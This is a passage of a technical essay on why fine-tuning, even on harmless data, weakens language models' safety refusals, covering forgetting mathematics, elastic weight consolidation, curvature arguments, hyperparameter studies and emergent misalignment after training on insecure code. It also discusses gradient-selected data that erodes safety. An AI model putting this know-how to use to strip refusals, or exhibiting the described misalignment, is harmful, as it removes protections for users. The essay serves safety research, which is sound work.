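A third view treats refusing as a skill like any other, which a model forgets during fine-tuning just as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its earlier sums. Learning something unrelated, such as how to write longer answers in a new style, can change weights that refusals depend on, and on this view that is enough to explain the damage. How much the model forgets depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the refusal loss curves in that direction.

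### The quadratic formula

Let $\theta_1$ be the weights at the end of safety training and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. If the change is small, the refusal loss $L_1$ rises by

$$L_1(\theta_1+\Delta)-L_1(\theta_1)\approx h^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

where $h$ is the gradient of the refusal loss at $\theta_1$ and $H$ is its Hessian. In a model that is saturated on its refusal data, $h$ is close to zero and only the second term remains. In terms of the eigenvectors $v_i$ of $H$ and their curvatures $\lambda_i$, the forgetting is then

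$$\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i^\top\Delta)^2$$

Moving twice as far in the same direction therefore does four times the damage.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The formula suggests a way to prevent forgetting. If the old data are no longer available, we can put the quadratic estimate of the old loss in their place and train on the new task with that estimate added. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called this elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Training on a new task B after an old task A minimises

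$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

where $\theta^*_A$ are the weights after task A, $F_i$ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for weight $i$, and $c$ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight has, in effect, a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The probability distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_A)$ contains all the information about the weights that the data from the old task, A, provide. They approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the weights learned on task A, and the Gaussian's negative logarithm is the penalty. The Fisher matrix can replace the Hessian because the two agree near a minimum of the loss.

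Suppose a new task requires $a + b = 1$, and the refusal loss is $25a^2 + 0.25b^2$, as before. Plain gradient descent on $(a+b-1)^2$ moves both weights to 0.5, which raises the refusal loss by 6.3. With a weak EWC penalty, training ends near $a = 0.01$ and $b = 0.99$, and the refusal loss rises by only 0.25. A penalty equally strong on both weights would keep them equal, so it could limit the rise in refusal loss only by leaving the new task partly unlearned.

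Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty kept it from learning the later ones properly, and EWC avoided both problems. They also trained networks on sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play in each game scored 1. With ordinary training, the total score never reached 1. With EWC, the network learned several games, though it fell short of ten separately trained networks.

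They also found a weakness in their measure of importance, the Fisher matrix. They added random noise to the weights of a network that played the game Breakout. Noise only in directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix should have left the score unchanged, but it lowered the score as much as noise that just avoided the most important weights. A Fisher matrix can therefore miss directions that matter, which is a reason for caution about Guo and colleagues' finding that refusals depend on only a few directions.

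### Why a random update should do almost no harm

If only a few directions matter for refusals, it is puzzling that fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs them at all. A random update to $n$ weights puts, on average, only $d/n$ of its squared length into any given set of $d$ directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate the expected damage from a random update of length $\eta$ as

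$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(F)$$

plus smaller terms. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(F)$, is the sum of all the curvatures.

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights, and the refusal loss has a curvature of 50 in 1,000 directions and none elsewhere. An update of length 1 that lies entirely in those sensitive directions raises the loss by 25, which is half the curvature times the squared length. A random update of the same length raises it by about 0.000003. To raise the refusal loss noticeably, a fine-tuning update of this length must therefore lie much more in the sensitive directions than a random update does.

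### Gradients that pass through the old weights

One answer is that the old task shapes the gradients of every later task. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compare the damage from a real update with the expected damage from a random one of the same length:

$$\alpha=\frac{n\,\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\operatorname{tr}(H)\,|\Delta|^2}$$

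A typical random update has $\alpha = 1$. In the example above, an update entirely within the 1,000 sensitive directions has $\alpha = 8$ million.

The researchers trained image classifiers of three designs on some of the classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and then on other classes. Nearly 10% of the update from the new classes, measured by squared length, fell on the 0.06% of directions in which the old task's loss rises most steeply. This made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random updates would have. The alignment persisted throughout the 80 steps they measured. It also appeared when the second task was to judge the sentiment of sentences, so it doesn't require the two tasks to have similar data.

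A small network with output $10h_1 + 0.1h_2$ shows how this can happen. Each hidden value $h_j$ is the input multiplied by a trainable weight $w_j$. With an input of 1 and a loss of half the squared error, the curvature is 100 along $w_1$ and 0.01 along $w_2$. If the network is then trained on a new example on which its output is wrong by $e$, the gradient is $10e$ along $w_1$ and $0.1e$ along $w_2$. Almost all of the update therefore changes $w_1$, the weight to which the old task is most sensitive. The multipliers 10 and 0.1 determine both the old curvature and the new gradient, whatever the new example is about.

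Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing between them. Training with a penalty on large weights leaves each layer amplifying the same few directions. Gradients for new data and the effects of weight changes on the old task both pass through these layers, so both concentrate in the same small subspace. The effect requires at least two layers and grows with depth.

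The proof covers only the first step on the new task and assumes the new inputs are randomly rotated copies of the old ones. The experiments used small networks and didn't involve refusals. Still, they offer a plausible reason why training on style or length could damage refusals, since the gradients for both pass through the same layers.

They also show that severe forgetting doesn't require gradient balance. The linear term, $h^\top\Delta$, accounted for little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. But Peng and colleagues trained each network on a single task until its loss was very low, so there was no second task's gradient to balance the first. A chat model trained on both refusals and helpful answers might have a larger linear term.

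### A path that bends into the sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues propose instead that the fine-tuning gradient can start at right angles to the sensitive directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path into them. They treat safety as a set of skills, each with its own distribution of ideal answers, and measure damage to a skill by how much the average log-probability of those answers falls.

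Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for one skill at the start of fine-tuning, $P$ the projection onto its $d$ steepest directions, and $g$ the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. Each of the $d$ largest curvatures is at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
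2. The fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to those directions, so $|Pg| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The path bends towards them, with $|F^{1/2}P(\nabla g)g| \ge \gamma$.

Here $\nabla g$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and $(\nabla g)g$ describes how the gradient changes along the path. If training follows the gradient continuously, the weights after time $t$ have moved by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

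For small steps, $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The first term hardly enters the sensitive directions, because of the second condition. The second term does, because of the third, so the curvature-weighted drift into those directions is at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. By the quadratic formula, the damage is half the square of this drift:

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

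Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this lower bound by 16, and tripling it multiplies the bound by 81.

For example, suppose the refusal loss is $25a^2$ and the fine-tuning loss is $-b-ab$, with training starting at $a=b=0$. At first, the fine-tuning gradient lies entirely along $b$, which has no effect on refusals. But as $b$ grows, the term $-ab$ produces a gradient along $a$. After time $t$, $b$ is about $t$ and $a$ is about $t^2/2$. The refusal loss is 0.0006 at $t=0.1$, 0.01 at $t=0.2$ and 0.16 at $t=0.4$.

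Springer and colleagues think this explains why safety can collapse so quickly. It does explain how refusals could seem stable at first and then deteriorate fast. But if the fine-tuning gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the start, the drift grows as $t$ and the damage grows as $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. The collapse that Qi and colleagues saw within five gradient steps therefore doesn't require the $t^4$ mechanism, which starts more slowly.

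The two answers also disagree about the first step. Peng and colleagues find strong alignment with the steep directions immediately, whereas the second condition assumes almost none. Both could be right, but only about different cases of fine-tuning.

### A gap in the fourth-power law

The proof of the fourth-power law doesn't hold for small $t$. The quadratic formula leaves out a remainder of order $|\Delta|^3$. Because the weights move a distance roughly proportional to $t$, this remainder can be of order $t^3$. At $t=0.01$, $t^3$ is a hundred times as large as $t^4$, so the remainder could be larger than the bound.

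Changing the refusal loss in the example to $25(a-b^2/2)^2$ shows that this matters. At the start, the gradient is still zero and the curvatures are 50 and 0, so all three conditions hold with the same $\gamma$. But fine-tuning now moves the weights almost exactly along the curve $a=b^2/2$, where the refusal loss is zero. At $t=0.4$ the loss is 0.0003 instead of 0.16, and for small $t$ it grows as $t^8$.

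A real network's path would rarely follow such a curve this closely, so growth of at least $t^4$ may still be common. But the three conditions don't guarantee it, although Springer and colleagues claim they do. Slower-growing terms may also obscure this growth. If we add $0.25b^2$ to the original refusal loss of $25a^2$, the small curvature along $b$ raises the loss more than the bend in the path does until about $t=0.2$.

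### Experiments on overlap

To test the first condition, Springer and colleagues computed approximate Fisher matrices for individual weight matrices, using 100 safe replies from BeaverTails. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Part of this result was unavoidable, because they compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers, and a matrix built from 100 such gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is more informative.

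Next, they fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Llama 3.2, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
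| GSM8K, 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca examples in the fifth row by their gradients, expecting them to weaken safety.

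For each model, Springer and colleagues then used the compressed weight changes to compute an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, which is twice the damage that the quadratic formula predicts. When they trained all the weights, the bad-advice datasets scored similarly to the openly harmful data, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca examples, which did more damage to Llama than the bad medical advice but had overlap scores that didn't clearly differ from those of the harmless datasets.

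This exception matters because the advice datasets deliberately contain bad advice, whereas the selected Alpaca examples are the clearest case of harmless-looking data that badly damage safety. The theory most needs to explain this kind of damage. The score also showed no clear relationship with harmfulness in the LoRA models. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which makes the original Fisher matrix less informative.

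These experiments test the quadratic formula more than the fourth-power law. They didn't measure $\gamma$ or the gradient's initial overlap with the sensitive directions, and they didn't track the damage over time. To test the law, researchers could save copies of a model after $t$, $2t$ and $4t$ of training and check whether the refusal loss rises about sixteenfold from each copy to the next.

### If the refusal gradient does not start at zero

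In their main argument, Springer and colleagues assume that before fine-tuning the model already gives each skill's ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities. Each skill's loss is then at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so there are no opposing gradients between skills. Gradients from different examples within a single skill could still cancel each other. The one-parameter model with 90% "refuse" labels satisfies the assumption if we count all its labels as one skill, but not if we count "refuse" and "comply" as two.

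They also give a weaker condition that they say is sufficient. For some constant $C$, every small enough change $\Delta$ must raise the skill's loss by at least

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta-C|\Delta|^3$$

The model no longer has to match the ideal answers perfectly, but its gradient still has to be zero. If the gradient had length 0.1, a step of 0.01 against it would lower the loss by about 0.001, but with $C=1$ the condition allows a fall of at most 0.000001. For any $C$, a small enough step against a nonzero gradient breaks the condition. The weaker condition therefore also rules out gradient balance between skills.

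If the refusal gradient $h$ is nonzero, the linear term returns and changes the refusal loss by about $-t\,h^\top g$ early in fine-tuning. The damage grows in proportion to time if the two gradients conflict, but refusals get stronger at first if they agree.

Suppose the refusal loss in the example is $25a^2+0.1b$, and other training data had balanced its pull on $b$ until fine-tuning began. At $t=0.1$, the linear term adds 0.01 to the loss, about sixteen times as much as the bend in the path. The bend adds more than the linear term only after about $t=0.25$. EWC wouldn't account for the linear term, because its penalty is derived on the assumption that the old loss is at a minimum.

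The early growth of the refusal loss could therefore help to distinguish the explanations:

| State at the start of fine-tuning | Early damage grows as | Doubling the time multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero refusal gradient in conflict with the new gradient | $t$ | 2 |
| Zero refusal gradient, new gradient already in steep directions | $t^2$ | 4 |
| Zero refusal gradient, path bends into steep directions later | typically $t^4$ | 16 |

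### Forgotten skills that remain in the network

A higher loss doesn't mean that a network has erased a skill. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kotha and colleagues (2024) in which a different prompt restored abilities that a language model seemed to have lost. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance falls but the underlying knowledge remains.

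In their safety example, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten conversations that gave it the identity of a fully obedient assistant. After ten epochs, its safety score on AdvBench had fallen from 100% to 0%. They then trained it for ten epochs on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score returned to about 99%. Like Guo and colleagues' ten-example recovery, this result needs a comparison with a model that never had safety training.

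An experiment with invented biographies is more convincing. Zheng and colleagues taught a new model facts about 100,000 fictional people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps. They then took copies of the model saved during this training, retrained them on half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the final one. The retraining data didn't contain the facts needed for the second half, so the model had kept those facts but stopped using them to answer questions.

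During those first 150 steps, Zheng and colleagues also found that the old and new tasks had opposing gradients. This conflict arises during fine-tuning and doesn't require the gradients to have been balanced beforehand. EWC barely helped, raising the final accuracy on old questions from 11.2% to 13.5%. Freezing the lowest layers raised it to as much as 44%, but those layers had not stood out as especially important in EWC's Fisher values. This counts against using local curvature alone to find the weights that matter, at least with the diagonal approximation.

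In the safety example, freezing the lowest six layers cut the jailbreak rate after fine-tuning from 99.8% to 1.2%. This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' view that the last layers are the weak point, unless freezing mainly stopped the model from learning the ten new conversations.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. They compared losses on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning three chat models, and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.99. On other kinds of data, the correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. But the correlation would still be 1 if every loss fell by the same amount. A stable pattern of losses on harmful text also doesn't show that the model would still refuse.

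Palit and colleagues found a shared change of this kind when they studied how facts become inaccessible. They trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of fictional people, A and B, with a different set of answers for each group. They then trained it on new people whose answers came only from group B's set. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

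The collapse came from a shift common to all the facts. Questions about different people have a similar form, so they produce similar activations, and a weight update for one question affects the others. Because all the new answers came from one set, the updates pushed the model's answers to every question towards that set. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits, only the slow decline remained. In this network, the shift reversed once the model had learned the individual new facts.

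The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. The model later recovered its old facts when the new ones were arbitrary, but not when the new ones concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

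Refusals may fail in the same way. In the earlier two-parameter example, a fall in $b$, the general tendency to refuse, was enough to stop all refusals. If fine-tuning on direct answers applies a shift to every prompt, that shift would lower $b$. It might also explain why Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety worsen and then recover during benign fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues tested only facts. To repeat their experiment with refusals, researchers could remove the largest component of each weight update from a fine-tuned chat model and check whether it refuses again.

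## The view that careless fine-tuning and measurement explain most of it

Sceptics argue that careless fine-tuning and poor measurement explain most of the results. Researchers choose the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and poor choices can damage any of a model's skills. Some safety tests may also count a damaged model as dangerous. If the sceptics are right, the loss of refusals is weak evidence of how safety training works.

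### Gentler settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation choices, not an inherent trade-off, often cause the damage. They fine-tuned Llama models on Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, another instruction dataset, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient steps. Good choices cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% while the models stayed as useful. (They identified unsafe replies by keywords, which can miss a reply that apologises and then answers.)

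They also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during training. In its usual form, the average moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current weights $\theta_k$ after each step:

$$\bar\theta_k = (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + \alpha\,\theta_k$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the average of a weight that jumps between +1 and −1 swings only between about +0.05 and −0.05. If the weight instead moves steadily in one direction, the average stays nine steps behind it. So averaging could protect refusals by damping erratic movement or just by keeping the model closer to where it started. Kim and colleagues report that averaging gave better results than existing methods that need extra safety data.

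Still, refusals weaken under settings that few people would call careless. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a benign dataset, using the officially recommended learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128, and the harmfulness rate still rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned with LoRA at the same learning rate, which is a tenth of the LoRA rate that Guo and Vishnubhotla used. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, with five random seeds for each combination. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one setting is a few percentage points safer than another.

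When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a model samples answers $y$ according to its own probabilities, the average gradient of their log-probability is

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log p(y) = \nabla\sum_y p(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. At the start, such training has noise but no consistent direction. Human-written answers differ from the model's own, so they do push it in a consistent direction. The settings determine how far that push carries the model, but the push itself comes from the data.

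### Why large steps forget more

Developers usually choose settings by performance on the new task, which can lead them to pick the ones that cause the most forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use software tools. Lowering both the learning rate and the batch size reduced the model's score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but left its average score on earlier abilities 9.27 points higher. That average covers nine categories, only two of which concern safety. If the categories count equally, a 45-point fall in refusals alone would lower the average by only 5 points.

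Qi and colleagues found that smaller batches made the damage worse, which seems to contradict this, but they kept the learning rate fixed, whereas Joshi and colleagues lowered it along with the batch size. At a fixed learning rate, cutting the batch from 64 examples to 16 means four times as many steps over one epoch, so the weights can change more.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that higher learning rates did more damage to general abilities even when models were compared at the same training loss. They tested four models of about 1 billion parameters. The result suggests that learning less is not the only reason gently trained models forget less.

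Rofin and colleagues found that a longer step changes the model's internal representations roughly in proportion to its length, but brings diminishing returns on the new task. If a step of length $s$ lowers the task loss by $s - s^2/2$, for example, a step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.095 and a step of 1 by 0.5. For the same reduction in loss, the long steps therefore change the representations about twice as much. They didn't test refusals, but their finding is a good reason to think that gentle settings can do more than slow training down.

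### Safety scores and lost ability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that a safety score is hard to interpret unless we also know whether the model has learned its new task and can still write coherently. They fine-tuned four models on five datasets with four LoRA settings, for five epochs each, and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. On the four datasets with checkable answers, they picked the version of each model with the highest accuracy, as a developer might. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, marked as harmful:

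| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k (science with reasoning) | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

The two largest increases came from training the Qwen models on ARC. Every answer in ARC is a single letter, so these increases partly reflect the judge's mistake about single-letter replies. Apart from these two cases and Llama 1B on BoolQ, no rate rose by more than 3 points. Qwen 4B became much safer on the other three datasets.

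The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B looked safer than the original model on one set of prompts and less safe on another. For Llama 1B, the share of harmful replies often fell between the first and fifth epochs while the share of requests it complied with rose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety recover with more training and Fraser and colleagues didn't, possibly because Fraser's group measured compliance.

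But measurement error doesn't explain all the damage. The table leaves out Alpaca, which has no standard measure of accuracy but produced some of the best-known collapses. Choosing the most accurate version also favours late epochs, by which time safety had often recovered. A developer who stopped after one epoch could therefore get a less safe model. Lost ability can also make a model look safer. Qi and colleagues found that extra epochs didn't reliably increase harmfulness, and suggest this is because overfitted models also became worse at writing harmful answers.

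### What LoRA and sharpness-aware training prevent

If refusals disappear only when training damages the whole model, attack success should rise only when general ability falls. Guo and colleagues measured both after training on Alpaca in three ways: changing all the weights, LoRA, and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). Sharpness-aware training first shifts the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

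| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples | Attack success, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, all weights | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, all weights | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
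| Qwen 2.5, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama had an attack success rate of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%. Qwen's figures were 7.3% and 74.3%.

The Llama results support the sceptics. Training all the weights on 100 examples lowered the model's MMLU score by 13.6 points, and after 5,000 examples the score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The training was rough, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which is 2.5 times the rate recommended for Llama 2, and batches of 20, which is less than a sixth of the recommended size.

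Qwen is the exception. Training all its weights on 100 examples raised attack success by 56 points but lowered MMLU by less than 5. With ASAM, attack success rose by 25 points while MMLU fell by 1. A model can therefore lose many of its refusals without a general collapse.

LoRA's good results with 100 examples are harder to interpret. With batches of 32, five epochs are only about 20 steps, and Guo and colleagues didn't report how well the models had learned from Alpaca. LoRA may have protected refusals, or it may have barely changed the model. With 5,000 examples, or nearly 800 steps, attack success reached 44.8% in Llama, while MMLU fell by just 3.3 points. In Qwen, attack success rose only to 9.1%, so longer LoRA training doesn't damage every model equally.

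### Misalignment that appears late

Training for too long might also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences on subjects such as power, violence and deception, and another language model scored the completions.

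Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than copies fine-tuned on secure code with both random seeds. Three others were with only one seed. In the seven affected runs, the last saved copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the task on average. In five of the seven, stopping there kept at least 90% of the task performance. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide the saved copies needed for early stopping. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default instead removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

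A difference can be real without being statistically significant, so the last "safe" point may come after misalignment has begun. The pattern also depended on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of its training progress without significant misalignment. Early stopping may also sometimes only hide the problem. With hostile system prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the 52–53% for the fully trained version, compared with 21–27% for the copy trained on secure code.

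Other results make it less likely that overtraining is the whole explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule didn't prevent it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), both the misalignment and how easily it could apparently be reversed depended heavily on superficial features of the training data.

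These experiments are only indirect evidence about refusals. In one test, GPT-4o refused 99.0% of harmful requests before training on insecure code and 98.1% after, so emergent misalignment isn't the same failure as losing refusals. Schreiber and Goldstein's main comparison also subtracts any damage from training on secure code, but damage from harmless data is what benign fine-tuning research tries to explain. Refusals can disappear much earlier in training, as they did within 25 steps in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

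### Prevention or delay

Gentle settings might prevent the loss of refusals or only delay it. In the earlier example of a new task that requires $a+b=1$, plain gradient descent ends at the same point for any learning rate below 0.5, so a lower rate takes longer but does the same damage. Early stopping doesn't help much either, because the refusal loss has already reached 86% of its final rise when gradient descent is 93% of the way to that point.

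Rofin and colleagues' comparison at equal loss suggests that gentle training can produce a safer model. But on Llama, LoRA seems to delay the damage more than prevent it. Similarly, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that constraining a model's internal features worked against emergent misalignment for one epoch but failed with further training. To tell prevention from delay, researchers could train models at several learning rates until they perform equally well on the new task, then keep training and see whether their refusal rates converge.

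Careful settings may prevent the damage, but refusals are still fragile in practice if ordinary settings remove them. Qi and colleagues followed official guidance for Llama 2, and Schreiber and Goldstein had to depart from OpenAI's default to reduce misalignment in GPT-4o. A developer who looks only at the new task has no reason to accept a slightly lower score to protect refusals.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with eight related public models. On average, the related models scored 4.9 points lower on safety and 9.5 points lower on general ability. Excluding the pretrained base model, which was one of the eight, the differences are 3.1 and 9.0 points. A smaller Qwen group showed no average fall in safety. The sample isn't random and includes deliberately unsafe models, so it can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals.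 But it suggests that publicly shared models often lose general ability as well.

### Large steps and stable optima

Sensitivity to the learning rate is not evidence of gradient balance, because a large step can move a model out of a stable optimum as easily as an unstable one. Suppose two copies of the one-parameter model both have a refusal logit of 2.2, but one is balanced between "refuse" and "comply" labels and the other was trained only on "refuse" labels and stopped early. A single step on a "comply" example at a learning rate of 3 lowers the logit by 2.7 in both, so both start complying. At a learning rate of 0.3, the logit falls by only 0.27 and both keep refusing.

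Ten steps at 0.3 bring the logit almost exactly to zero in both copies. Most of the damage from the single large step therefore comes from the total amount of training, and the rest from doing it all in one step. Neither part depends on whether opposing gradients held the logit in place beforehand.

By the same reasoning, the success of gentle settings doesn't rule out a balance, because a balanced model can have a margin that small enough steps won't use up. Large steps also make it harder to tell the explanations apart by how fast the damage grows early on. The predictions about early growth apply only while the weights are close to their starting values, and a single large step can move them out of that range before anyone measures the damage.

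## Do safety gradients and task gradients oppose each other?

If refusals depend on a balance, the gradients of the refusal data and the other training data should point in opposite directions. Researchers can check this by comparing the two gradients in the same model. But most studies have compared the gradient of refusal data with that of new fine-tuning data, which had no part in any original balance.

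### What the cosine measures

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on safety data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals, and $g_t$ the gradient on a task. Their cosine is

$$\cos(g_s, g_t) = \frac{g_s^\top g_t}{|g_s|\,|g_t|}$$

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A small training step on the task, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the safety loss by about

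$$\Delta L_s \approx -\eta\, g_s^\top g_t = -\eta\,|g_s|\,|g_t|\cos(g_s, g_t)$$

A negative cosine therefore means the step makes refusals less likely. The size of the effect also depends on the lengths of the gradients, which the cosine does not measure. In a saturated model, the refusal gradient may be so short that a small step would barely reduce refusals, even with a cosine of −1.

If a model is trained on two data sources until it settles completely, their weighted gradients are equal and opposite, so the cosine between them is exactly −1. If $K$ sources have weighted gradients of equal length that cancel, the average cosine between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three sources and about −0.01 for a hundred. The gradients can therefore balance perfectly even when the cosines between individual datasets are close to zero. To detect this balance, researchers would have to compare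 the weighted gradient of the refusal data with that of all the other data pooled together, for which the cosine is again −1.

The gradient on a new fine-tuning dataset could have any cosine similarity with the gradient on the refusal data. A negative cosine would be indirect evidence that the refusal and helpfulness gradients had balanced each other only if the new data resembled the original helpfulness data and the refusal gradient was sizeable before fine-tuning began.

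### How a cosine near zero can hide conflict

Safety gradients seem to occupy few directions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, split the safety gradient of each weight matrix into perpendicular components and ranked them by size. In four chat models, the 20 largest components made up between 86% and 95% of the gradient's squared length, out of the thousands possible in a large matrix. (Short examples produce concentrated gradients whatever their subject, because each token adds only one such component.)

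Suppose the safety gradient has 92% of its squared length in 20 directions, their figure for Llama 3.1 8B, and a task gradient has 1% of its squared length in the same directions. If the two gradients were exactly opposite there, those directions would contribute only $-\sqrt{0.92 \times 0.01} \approx -0.1$ to the overall cosine. Slight agreement in the other directions could bring the total to zero.

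When the task and refusal gradients are at right angles, a task step doesn't change the refusal loss to first order, but it can still raise the loss if curvature is higher in the directions where the gradients conflict. Suppose the refusal loss is $25a^2 + 0.25b^2$, as before, and the weights are at $a = 0.01$ and $b = 1$. The refusal gradient is (0.5, 0.5), and a task gradient of (−1, 1) has a cosine of zero with it. A task step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to $a = 0.11$ and $b = 0.9$, and the refusal loss roughly doubles, from 0.25 to 0.51. The step lowers the loss a little along $b$ but raises it much more along $a$, where the curvature is a hundred times higher.

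Sampling noise also pulls cosines towards zero. If each gradient is an average over $n$ independent examples, and $B_s$ and $B_t$ are the two datasets' gradient noise scales in examples, then approximately

$$\text{measured cosine} \approx \frac{\text{true cosine}}{\sqrt{(1 + B_s/n)(1 + B_t/n)}}$$

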